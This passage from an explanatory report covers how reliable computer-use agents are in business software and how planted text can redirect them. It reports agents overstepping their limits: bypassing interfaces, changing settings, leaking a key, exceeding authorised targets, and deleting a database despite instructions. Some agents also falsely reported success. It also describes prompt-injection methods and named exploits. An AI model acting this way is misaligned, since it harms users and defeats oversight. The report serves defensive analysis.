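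On the versions of these questions that people also attempted, individuals got 90.8% right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. But people were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on arithmetic and logic, while the models showed the opposite pattern. This is a reason to have a person check an agent's reading of a screen, provided the person looks at the screen itself.

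It is a weaker argument for having a second model do the checking. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, found that eight models from different makers all failed on 16% of its 2,876 items in all three runs. GPT-6 Astra was tested later and scored highest overall, so that share may be lower for newer models. Even so, two models can agree on a wrong reading because the same picture is hard for both.

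### A thousand invoices

Suppose the furniture maker's agent enters 2% of invoices wrongly, and the company tries it on ten invoices before relying on it. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98^10, or about 82%. Over the next 1,000 invoices, the chance of no errors is roughly two in a billion, and the company should expect about 20 wrong entries.

The amount of work those 20 entries create depends mostly on whether anyone can see which ones they are. Suppose the agent stops with an error message each time it fails. The clerk then has a list of 20 invoices, and at five minutes each she can enter them herself in an hour and 40 minutes. Now suppose the agent finishes all 1,000 and reports success. To find the 20 wrong ones, she has to compare every entry with its invoice. Even at a minute each, that takes almost 17 hours, about ten times as long.

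She could check a sample instead. If she picks 50 invoices at random, she has about a 35% chance of finding no errors. If she finds one, she knows the agent makes mistakes but not where the other 19 are. Meanwhile, the company may be paying €4,810 on an invoice for €4,180. Suppliers will complain if they are paid too little, but they may not report an extra €630.

Many of the models' errors look plausible. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about 40% of the failures the researchers labelled were near misses, in which the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. An accounting system will usually reject an invoice with no supplier, but it has no basis for rejecting one with a wrong digit unless it compares the amount with an order.

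An agent that reliably flagged its doubtful work could shorten the clerk's list. Rabanser and colleagues make this part of their definition of reliability: an agent's stated confidence should separate the work that will turn out right from the work that won't. If an agent marked 50 invoices as doubtful and all 20 errors were among them, the clerk could find every error by checking only those 50. Current models are some way from this. Most of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined came without a warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers did not label the correct answers in this way, so it isn't known whether doubt is a sign of error.

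Real errors will also be less evenly spread than assumed in the arithmetic. If one supplier prints its customer number where others print the invoice number, the agent may get every invoice from that supplier wrong. The clerk can correct those invoices quickly once she notices the pattern. But a sample may not include any invoices from that supplier, and the trial may not have included any either.

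### Damage without an attacker

An agent can also do damage outside the work the clerk asked for, and that damage is even harder to see in an average. Rabanser and colleagues leave harm out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average.

*OSWorld 2.0*, the benchmark of long office tasks, includes eight separate checks for serious side effects on some of its tasks, such as whether the agent has exposed a planted password or key, corrupted the user's documents, filled the disk or given an account extra privileges. The results do not necessarily affect the task score, so an agent can earn full marks even if it has caused one of these problems.

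In one run, an agent uploaded a software project to a shared code repository as instructed, but included a file containing a secret access key. In another, an agent was mixing audio on a machine with about 398 MB of free space. It noticed the space was low, downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway and filled the disk. Nobody had told the agents to protect the key or leave room on the disk. A careful employee would have done both without being told, but it is hard to list in advance every mistake such an employee would avoid.

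Obstacles seem to bring out riskier behaviour. The benchmark team went through 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and counted the tasks in which the agent avoided the normal route through the software:

| Behaviour, out of 108 tasks for each model | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Read hidden data from the browser or an application | 16 | 14 |
| Bypassed the visible interface in any way | 27 | 45 |
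| Of these, changed system settings | 6 | 35 |
| Of these, forced a program to close | 11 | 12 |

In one case, after an unexpected message appeared, the agent repeatedly shut down the office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Many of the other detours may have been harmless, and the counts don't show how often anything was lost. In a test environment, a script that skips a form may just be a quicker way to the same result, but in enterprise software the form often contains the company's checks, such as a warning that an invoice has already been paid.

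Older agents had cruder versions of the same faults. *Towards Capable and Secure Autonomous Computer-Use Agents* (Mahdy and Rubio-Medrano, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet installed software without consent every time it worked on a planning task. The agents in this small study also often reported success without doing the required steps. Each task had only five trials, so the study is useful mainly as history.

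An agent that completes a task may still have broken the company's stated rules. ST-WebAgentBench, an early benchmark for this, gave web agents policies to follow and counted a task as properly done only if the agent broke none of them. *OSGuard* (2026), a successor that covers whole desktops, adds hazards to ordinary tasks, so that an agent can complete the request while violating a constraint it should have preserved. It also tests guardrails, automatic checkers that judge an action before the agent carries it out. The best one judged 79.9% of isolated actions correctly and did substantially worse on actions from full runs. According to *OSGuard*, the situations that mislead the agents are also hard for the guardrails to recognise.

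That result differs from the customer-service benchmark in the previous section, where agents respected explicit prohibitions in more than 91% of runs. The rules in that benchmark were probably easier to recognize at the moment they applied. An agent can easily match "Do not change this customer's address" to a command that changes an address. But whether it is safe to overwrite a spreadsheet depends on what the spreadsheet contains and who else needs it, and the agent can't learn either from a picture of the "Save" button.

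The newest models act against the user's intentions much less often. OpenAI tested several models on computer tasks chosen because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. The outcome went against what the user intended 22.0% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, 18.3% for Claude Fable 5, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's automatic reviewer of agent actions reduced the rate to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Rates on everyday work should be lower, since these tasks were chosen to be difficult. OpenAI also ran the test itself, and its own model came first, but the drop from 22.0% to 2.4% between two of its models is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

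OpenAI built another test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible cybersecurity task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The 48% is disturbing because the trigger was a task the model could not easily complete, and business software produces plenty of those. An agent whose account lacks permission to post an invoice, for example, can report the problem or look for another way in. Results from cybersecurity tasks may not carry over to accounting, though. The zero for GPT-6 Astra also calls for some caution, since a true rate of up to about 1% would still be plausible after, say, 300 runs without a violation. The 2.4% on ordinary computer tasks is probably the better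 guide for a company. At that rate, an agent that met 1,000 similarly difficult situations in a year would mishandle about 24 of them.

Such accidents have also happened outside tests. Rabanser and colleagues cite two from 2025. An AI assistant from Replit, a company that sells programming tools, deleted a business's live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator made a purchase its user had not authorised, without getting the required confirmation. Neither agent was working in an accounting or customer-records system, and the Replit assistant wrote code and commands instead of clicking through screens. Companies have little reason to publicise such accidents, so two known cases are almost no evidence of how common they are. In both cases, the safeguard worked only if the model followed it. Replit's user had relied on a written prohibition, and OpenAI had trained Operator to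 ask before placing an order.

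## How can text on a business screen redirect an agent?

Replit's assistant deleted a database although its user had told it not to. A language model can also make the opposite mistake and follow an instruction its user never gave. Prompt injection exploits the fact that the user's request and the contents of the screen reach the model in one stream, and nothing in the software enforces a boundary between instructions and information.

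### One stream, no boundary

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it converts a screenshot into similar units. In each round of the working loop, the go-between program sends the model the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a record of the earlier steps and the latest screenshot. The model uses the whole sequence to predict what should come next. Labels mark which part came from the user, and developers train their models to give that part more weight. But the labels are also input, and training makes a model likely to follow them without guaranteeing that it will.

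Security specialists have seen a similar problem before with databases. Many business programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. If a program inserts a visitor's text directly into a command, the visitor can type part of a command instead of a name, and the database will run it. This is called SQL injection, and for years attackers could use it to gain access to an entire database through an ordinary field on a web page.

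Databases have a reliable fix for injected commands, the parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the supplier's name, and the database treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value. If someone types a command into the name field, the database stores it as the supplier's name instead of running it.

Language models do not separate data from instructions, argues David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published on 8 December 2025, he writes that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prefer its user's instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks, but in his view these methods all impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore sees a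 good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He notes that researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after companies had built SQL into websites everywhere, and it took a decade of breaches to establish better habits. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

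Separating instructions from data would not suit an agent's work very well. A database can store a supplier's name without interpreting it, but an agent has to understand an invoice to act on it. Business documents are also full of legitimate instructions, such as "payment within 30 days" or a request to deliver to the side entrance. In the purchase-order task from *OSWorld 2.0*, the agent had to follow new rules that a manager posted in the team chat while it was working. It would have failed that task if it ignored every instruction on the screen, but an agent that obeys them all would also follow instructions from a stranger. The agent has to work out who wrote the text and whether that person is entitled to give the instruction, which a screenshot often doesn't show.

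People have this weakness too. Fraudsters have long sent accounts departments letters announcing a supplier's new bank details, and some clerks believe them. David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with extensive permissions that uses them on behalf of somebody who has few. The comparison also fits the deceived clerk. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises companies to limit the likelihood of confusion and the damage it can do instead. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may be the wrong place for a language model.

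A clerk has an advantage over the agent because she may remember that the timber supplier has used the same bank for ten years, or that she spoke to its owner on Tuesday. The agent generally knows only what it has read during the task and any notes the company has given it.

### The invoice again, with an outsider

Suppose an outsider sends the furniture maker an invoice that appears to come from its timber supplier but contains text meant for the agent. The agent opens it in step 1, as it opens every invoice. If the attack works, the agent prepares a payment to the outsider's bank account in step 5 and releases it in step 6. The outsider has no account in the company's systems, but the agent can release the payment because it works with the clerk's permissions. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, describes the same sequence in general terms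 and adds that the user never sees the attack.

An approval step before the payment would give the clerk a chance to stop it, but she would have to compare the account number with the one the company already has on file. Comparing the payment with the invoice can catch a misread digit, but in this case the two may match because the invoice came from the outsider.

The outsider might want information instead of money. The agent has the mailbox open and is about to write to the supplier in step 7, so it could send the wrong person the customer list or other suppliers' prices. The company will eventually notice a missing €4,180 when someone reconciles the bank statement, but it may not notice that its customer list was copied, because it still has the original.

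### Where outsiders can write

Much of the text in a company's systems comes from people outside it.

| System | What outsiders can put there | Routine work in which an agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Messages, invoices and other attachments | Sorting the inbox, entering invoices |
| Service desk | Tickets, replies and uploaded screenshots | Answering or forwarding requests |
| Customer records | Enquiries from a web form, names and notes that customers type themselves | Preparing a sales call, updating an account |
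| Purchasing | Quotations, order confirmations and delivery notes | Comparing offers, matching deliveries to orders |
| Personnel | CVs and cover letters | Ranking applicants |

The last row matches an example from David C, in which a recruiter's software scores CVs and a candidate hides text in his CV to get an interview. Because the company invites applications, the candidate can get his text into the software without using the software himself.

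Text from outsiders can also reach an agent through a company's internal records. Someone fills in a web form, the form creates a customer record, and a week later an agent opens that record in the company's own system, where the text looks much like a note from a colleague. Telling the agent to trust internal records and be careful with the web therefore doesn't protect it from this text. The agent's trust should depend on who wrote the text, but many systems don't track who wrote each field.

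### What a screen adds

An agent that works through an API can request just the amount, supplier and due date of an invoice. The supplier's name could still contain planted text, but the agent doesn't need to read the comments, the attachments or the rest of the inbox. An agent that works through the screen receives everything on it, whether or not the task needs it, including any notification that has just appeared.

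A desktop session also gives the agent access to more systems than the API connection in this example, which leads to only one. The agent can reach the mailbox, the accounting system, the browser and whatever else the clerk has open, so text that arrives in one program can cause an action in another. Mahdy and Rubio-Medrano saw navigation errors occasionally expose sensitive applications even without an attacker. They also found these older agents susceptible to prompt injection.

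Screen actions are also harder to check than named API commands. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of the evidence on agents up to August 2026, add that an injection can redirect the same mouse and keyboard that give an agent access to so much software. The accounting system receives the same click on "Release" whether the instruction came from the clerk or from text in an attachment.

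A modest advantage of working from screenshots is that the agent sees roughly what a person would see, so a clerk who is watching the screen and reading the small print has some chance of noticing the planted text too.

### Which access makes an attack harmful

Planted text can do little harm if the agent has little access. David C suggests imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools. If the agent can only look up opening hours, the attacker could do no more than that, but with the furniture maker's agent, the attacker could do anything the clerk can do while she is logged in.

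The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) gives a more detailed test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can steal data when an agent combines three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Bowley gives office examples in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*. The private data may be invoices, customer records or personnel files, the untrusted content may be customers' emails or suppliers' documents, and the way out may be email or a connection to another system. The combination is so common because office work ordinarily requires all three.

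Willison's test covers only theft of data, however. If the agent pays the wrong account, no secret has to leave the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) fills this hole by widening the third property to include changing things as well as communicating. In the wording that Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

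- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a ledger entry or a payment. Willison welcomed the addition in a later post, which Glama (2025) republished, because his version had left out risks worse than data theft. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval.

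The invoice task needs all three properties because the agent reads a stranger's document in step 1, opens the accounting system in step 2 and starts changing records in step 3. If the company removes any one property, the agent can no longer do part of the job. IBM's recruitment pilot removed one by limiting its agent to read-only commands. A furniture maker could do the same by letting the agent match invoices to orders while the clerk enters and pays the invoices.

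Meta's rule is a good first test, but an agent with only two of the three properties can still be dangerous, even though the diagram in Conffab's copy labels every pair "Safe". For example, an agent that reads messages from the public and can cancel deliveries could do real damage without seeing any private records. The rule's one-session limit also suits business systems poorly, because records outlast sessions. If one agent copies a stranger's text into a customer record on Monday and another opens that record on Thursday, each may satisfy the rule while the two together have all three properties.

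### Flaws in products that companies use

Security researchers have shown that outside text can make commercial business agents disclose data. The best-documented cases involve Microsoft and Salesforce, and both companies have had to make fixes more than once.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using the company's emails and files. The security company Aim Security found a flaw in it, EchoLeak, that could have let an attacker extract sensitive information from the Microsoft 365 services connected to a user's account. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 (Willison, 2025), Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May (Information Security Buzz), and it became public in June. It was "zero-click", meaning that the employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 for severity and said nobody had exploited it, according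 to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. EchoLeak is another case of the confused deputy problem, and the researchers' own complaint, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, was that an "underprivileged email" should have no connection to privileged data.

Noma Security found a flaw, ForcedLeak, in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. The flaw could have exposed those records and received a severity score of 9.4. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce restricted the web addresses to which its agents could send output and secured an expired web domain that an attacker could have used. It had made these changes by 8 September 2025, and the flaw became public on 25 September, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak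 Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Customers were also advised to search their existing sales enquiries for unusual entries, since any text already planted would still be in the records.

About a year later, on 24 September 2026, Zenity Labs published SalesBleed, another flaw in Agentforce. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attacker's text came in through a public web form and took effect when an agent later processed the resulting record during routine work. The attacker needed no login. Zenity's demonstration obtained company names and deal sizes, but the agent's search tool could typically also reach accounts and contacts. The data escaped despite the restriction on web addresses that Salesforce had used to fix ForcedLeak. Zenity reported the flaw in June, and Salesforce finished fixing it on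 18 August.

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three more zero-click ways to extract data from Copilot by email. Simonovich works at Cato Networks, which had since bought Aim Security, so the finding comes from the team behind EchoLeak. An employee could trigger the theft without opening the email, just by asking Copilot an ordinary work question, as Faisal (2026) explains in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed one on 17 September and the others on 11 and 15 November. Cato knows of no affected customers. Its researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

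Other reports from 2026 describe related weaknesses:

- In June, Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, described a flaw that could have allowed data theft after a single click.
- In July, Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reported that hidden text in Microsoft's system for managing software projects could lead coding agents to sensitive data, using the developer's permissions.
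- In August, the security company Varonis published CoSnitch, which began with a malicious link and could make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data. Microsoft repaired it on its servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*.

Microsoft and Salesforce confirmed the main flaws by fixing them, though the people who found these flaws mostly sell security products and have an interest in alarming people. How much harm the flaws caused is less certain. No victims are known, which is mildly reassuring, but an agent that leaks data uses access it is supposed to have, so the theft could be hard to distinguish from normal activity.

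The results of these repairs are what we would expect from David C's argument. Salesforce blocked one way for data to leave, and a year later researchers found another. Copilot, meanwhile, had gained new abilities, and Cato showed that several of them gave data new ways to leave. Such repairs are worth making, and every customer benefits at once because the vendors make them centrally, but the model still cannot reliably tell a stranger's text from its user's request.

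These flaws are indirect evidence about computer-use agents, because none of them depended on an agent operating a graphical interface. Copilot retrieved emails and files through its own search, and the Agentforce agent in SalesBleed used a tool that queries records. Computer-use agents share the underlying weakness, because the same kind of model reads the text, but the same repairs may not work for them. Salesforce could restrict where its agents sent their output because it controls the software that output passes through. An agent using a clerk's computer can send an email, upload a file or type into any form the browser can open, and no single vendor controls all of those channels.

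## How often do such attacks succeed against current models?

The flaws in Copilot and Agentforce show that planted text can redirect a business agent, but not how often such attacks succeed. Success rates published in 2026 range from zero to more than 90%, sometimes for the same model. In a September test by Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 did what the attacker wanted in only 2 of 2,800 attempts while operating software through a screen. In another 2026 test, an attacker that revised its text after each failure succeeded on 31% to 95% of tasks, depending on the model. These results don't conflict, because the tests counted different things and gave the attacker different advantages.

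### What the percentages count

To measure an attack success rate, testers give an agent an ordinary task and add text to something it will read to try to redirect it. They then check whether the attack achieved the attacker's goal, such as sending private data off the machine. A scenario is one pairing of a task with an attacker's goal, and testers usually attack each scenario many times.

Anthropic's screen test has 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Fable 5.1 failed twice, or in 0.07% of attempts. The failures were in different scenarios, so the attacker succeeded at least once in 2 of the 14 scenarios, or 14%. The per-attempt rate is closer to the risk from one stray message, and the per-scenario rate is closer to the risk from somebody who keeps trying.

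The results for a single model, Claude Opus 5, show how much the other conditions matter:

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, all safeguards on | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, no safeguards | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Whole desktop through the screen, no safeguards | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| The same, with extended thinking off | 3.57% | 4 of 14 |
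| Coding, earlier attacker, no safeguards | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, no safeguards | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, incoming text screened | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

Anthropic published the browser results in July 2026 and the rest in September. The safeguards are automatic checks around the model that scan for planted instructions or block dangerous actions. The browser test allowed 10 attempts per scenario, and the other tests allowed 200.

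Extended thinking is a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts. The row with it turned off corrects an earlier mistake. In July, Anthropic reported that 0.39% of attempts succeeded without extended thinking, in a single scenario. Gray Swan, the security company that supplies the attacking software, later found that those runs had used it. The corrected rate is 3.57%. Other changes to the test may account for some of the increase, but a company that had turned thinking off to make its agent faster would have been relying on a figure about one-ninth of the corrected one.

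The coding rows don't involve a graphical interface, but they are useful because the same model faced two attackers. Gray Swan trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The jump from 2.68% to 90.93% therefore comes mostly from the attacker, so a low success rate can mean either that the model is robust or that the test was weak.

### Two hundred attempts through the screen

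Earlier models were much easier to redirect. Anthropic reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a screen. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 11 of 14 scenarios (78.6%) without safeguards and in 8 of 14 (57.1%) with them.

The 17.8% is an average over some scenarios in which the agent was easy to redirect and others in which this attacker could hardly redirect it at all. If every attempt in every scenario had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios after about eight attempts and in practically all of them after a few dozen. The probability of failing 200 times in a row would be 0.822^200, or about 1 in 10^17, yet the attacker failed all 200 attempts in three of the 14 scenarios.

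Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded much less often, but the successes were clustered in the same way. With extended thinking on, all five successful attempts in the September test came in one scenario. If the five had been distributed at random among the 14 scenarios, the chance of all five being in the same one would be 1 in 14^4, or about 1 in 38,000.

The average may therefore describe almost no company. An outsider who keeps sending invoices to the furniture maker will probably succeed eventually if its invoice work resembles one of the weak scenarios, but will gain little from persistence if it resembles one of the strong ones. The company can't tell which from the published rate, and 14 scenarios are too few to include its own accounting system, its suppliers' documents and the instructions its clerk gives.

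The table compares several models on the screen test, all with extended thinking on:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | With incoming text screened | Scenarios, no safeguards | With incoming text screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 1.93% | 6 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
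| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

The row for Opus 4.8 comes from July and the others from September. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that 0.43% of single attempts succeeded against a model called Mythos Preview, compared with the 17.8% for Opus 4.6. Changes to the tests make such comparisons approximate, but a fall from 17.8% to 0.07% is far too large to be a measurement artifact. The difference between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 is five successful attacks versus two, which Anthropic treats as noise.

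Screening the incoming text made little difference here. The two best models did no better with it, and Opus 4.8 failed in one more scenario with it than without. A company that runs an agent on a whole desktop therefore shouldn't assume it gets the protection Anthropic reports for its browser products, which also have a check that blocks dangerous actions.

The newest models have fewer published results of this kind. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, although it follows some malicious instructions more readily than earlier models.

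A low success rate per attempt can also be enough for an attacker with many targets. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each attempt had a 0.07% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about half. The attempts would not be independent, though, because many of the companies would be running the same model on similar work, so the attacker might succeed against many of them or none.

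### Zero out of 129

The most quoted result of the year is that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in the browser. Anthropic tests the browser agent inside Cowork, its product for office work, with and without auto mode, a set of safeguards that screens incoming text and checks outgoing actions.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios, auto mode |
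|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July) | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (July) | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (July) | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Fable 5 (September) | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

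Safeguards made the biggest difference in these tests for Opus 4.8. The attacker succeeded at least once in well over half of the scenarios without them, but in only one attempt in 1,290 with them. Cowork always screens incoming text, so its customers can't run the model without safeguards, but the results without them matter to a company that builds its own agent on the same model.

A company can't assume that upgrading to a more capable model will make its agent harder to redirect. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, resisted attacks better without safeguards than the more capable Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Mythos 5 did worse than either, at 29.7%, although it was among the most robust models on the Gray Swan benchmark.

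Zero successes in 129 scenarios also leaves some uncertainty. If 2.3% of scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. This calculation assumes that the scenarios fairly represent the attacks an agent will meet. They don't quite, because professional testers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them against the newer ones. The result is strong evidence that auto mode stops attacks of that type, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who studies the current product and adjusts.

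One weakness in Fable 5.1's result comes from a different safety measure, which passes a request to an older model when Anthropic's filters flag it as possibly involving dangerous cybersecurity or biology. In the browser test without auto mode, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came in sessions that had gone to an older model, 20 of them to Opus 4.8. A customer who pays for the newest model may therefore be using an older one during an attack. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged them all low severity.

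### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark makes it possible to compare models from different companies. Gray Swan built it with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It draws its attacks from public competitions to attack leading models and keeps those that worked on several of them. The attackers' goals include stealing private data, destroying data and making unintended payments. The results give the probability that at least one of k attempts will succeed.

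In the July version, with 28 scenarios, the probability that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Models from other companies did considerably worse, with Meta's Muse Spark the closest at 16.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0%. A single attempt against Sol had a 3.1% chance of success, which is higher than the chance of success within 15 attempts against Opus 5.

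By September, the benchmark had nine more scenarios and several hundred new attacks, and the figure for Opus 5 had risen from 2.0% to 4.8%. The new attacks and scenarios probably explain the rise, since the model had not got worse. Anthropic's filters could also now pass requests to an older model, but those requests were no more vulnerable than the rest. Any figure from a fixed set of attacks will probably become too low as people invent new attacks.

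Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate in September, at 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Anthropic, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection but tested the other models as their makers offer them. However, Anthropic chose which results to publish, and Google's Gemini 4 models had not yet come out.

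On the same benchmark, Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it worked through a graphical interface. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time in that setting, 0.3% of the time when it was coding, and never when it used named commands. Results from one model on one benchmark don't prove that graphical interfaces are always riskier, but they give the furniture maker another reason to use an API where it has one.

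*FrontierBreach*, a test by the security company PromptArmor, puts the companies in a different order. It gives agents professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, that contain attacks based on ones PromptArmor has found in practice. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 7.6%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 at 10.0% each. The margins of error are about four points for Astra and the two Claude models, so Astra's lead over the Claude models could be chance, but Carbon's probably isn't.

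PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in a test that the leading models fail. Its test also provides little evidence about clicking through forms, so the 10.0% for Fable 5.2 can't be compared with the 0.07% for Fable 5.1. Comparing two OpenAI models is more informative because both were given the same test. The attack success rate was 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, more than four times the rate for Astra.

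Companies that buy agents from OpenAI, Google or Microsoft have less information than Anthropic's customers, who can look up a model's results by interface, number of attempts and safeguards. Most of the rates given here for OpenAI's and Google's models come from outside testers or a competitor's publication. OpenAI's 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra on difficult computer tasks is the rate at which the outcome went against the user's intention, a broader measure than resistance to planted text. Google offers an optional confirmation setting, but this is a control and doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. Microsoft has published severity ratings for flaws in Copilot, but a rating of 9.3 indicates how urgently a flaw needs repair, not how often an attack would work. Buyers of any of these products would benefit from asking for the attack success rate of the whole product on the interface they will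 use.

### When the attacker revises

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an attacker learns from failure. The team, from the search company Perplexity and two American universities, collected planted instructions that a working browser agent had come across on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They added older examples and rebuilt the surrounding pages without private information. The resulting benchmark has 38,675 attacked pages, each paired with a clean copy.

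The adaptive test used 1,024 tasks and seven models. The team first tried the original text. If that failed, other language models revised it based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts in total. A program checked the agent's answer and the state of the test environment to decide whether the attacker had reached the goal.

| Model | Original attack | After revision | Revised attacks on the agent's answer | Revised attacks that change something |
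|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The original attacks, which are somewhat like the planted text a company's agent might come across by chance, rarely worked. The revised attacks are closer to what a determined outsider could do, and they succeeded against every model on a large share of the tasks. GPT-5.5 had the best result before revision but the second best after it, so a test with fixed attacks can't be relied on even to rank models.

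The last two columns matter most for enterprise software. An attack on the answer makes the agent tell its user something the attacker wants, such as that an invoice is in order. An attack that changes something makes the agent alter the state of an application, for example by making a payment. Judging from the overall rates, about 70% of the tasks had attacks aimed at the answer, so those rates give more weight to misleading answers than to unwanted actions. Sonnet 5 was fairly resistant to attacks that change something, which had a success rate of 7.9%. But a misleading answer can also do harm if a clerk approves a payment because of it.

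These rates probably overstate what an ordinary outsider could achieve. The attacker in the test learned how the agent had responded and which parts of the goal it had missed. Someone who emails invoices to a furniture maker usually learns only whether the money arrives, and each new invoice gives the clerk another chance to notice the attack. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own tests, in which the attacker gets many attempts and trains on the same scenarios it will face.

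The measured success rate also depends on what a test counts as success. In a separate part of the study, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether each agent had followed the planted text while doing its task. Sonnet 5 followed it on at least 19.7% of the pages, yet the same kind of unrevised attack reached its goal on only 2.1% of tasks in the adaptive test. The rates probably differ because an agent can begin to follow an instruction without giving the attacker everything they wanted. On every page counted in that 19.7%, Sonnet 5 had recognised the attack when the researchers asked it to look for one.

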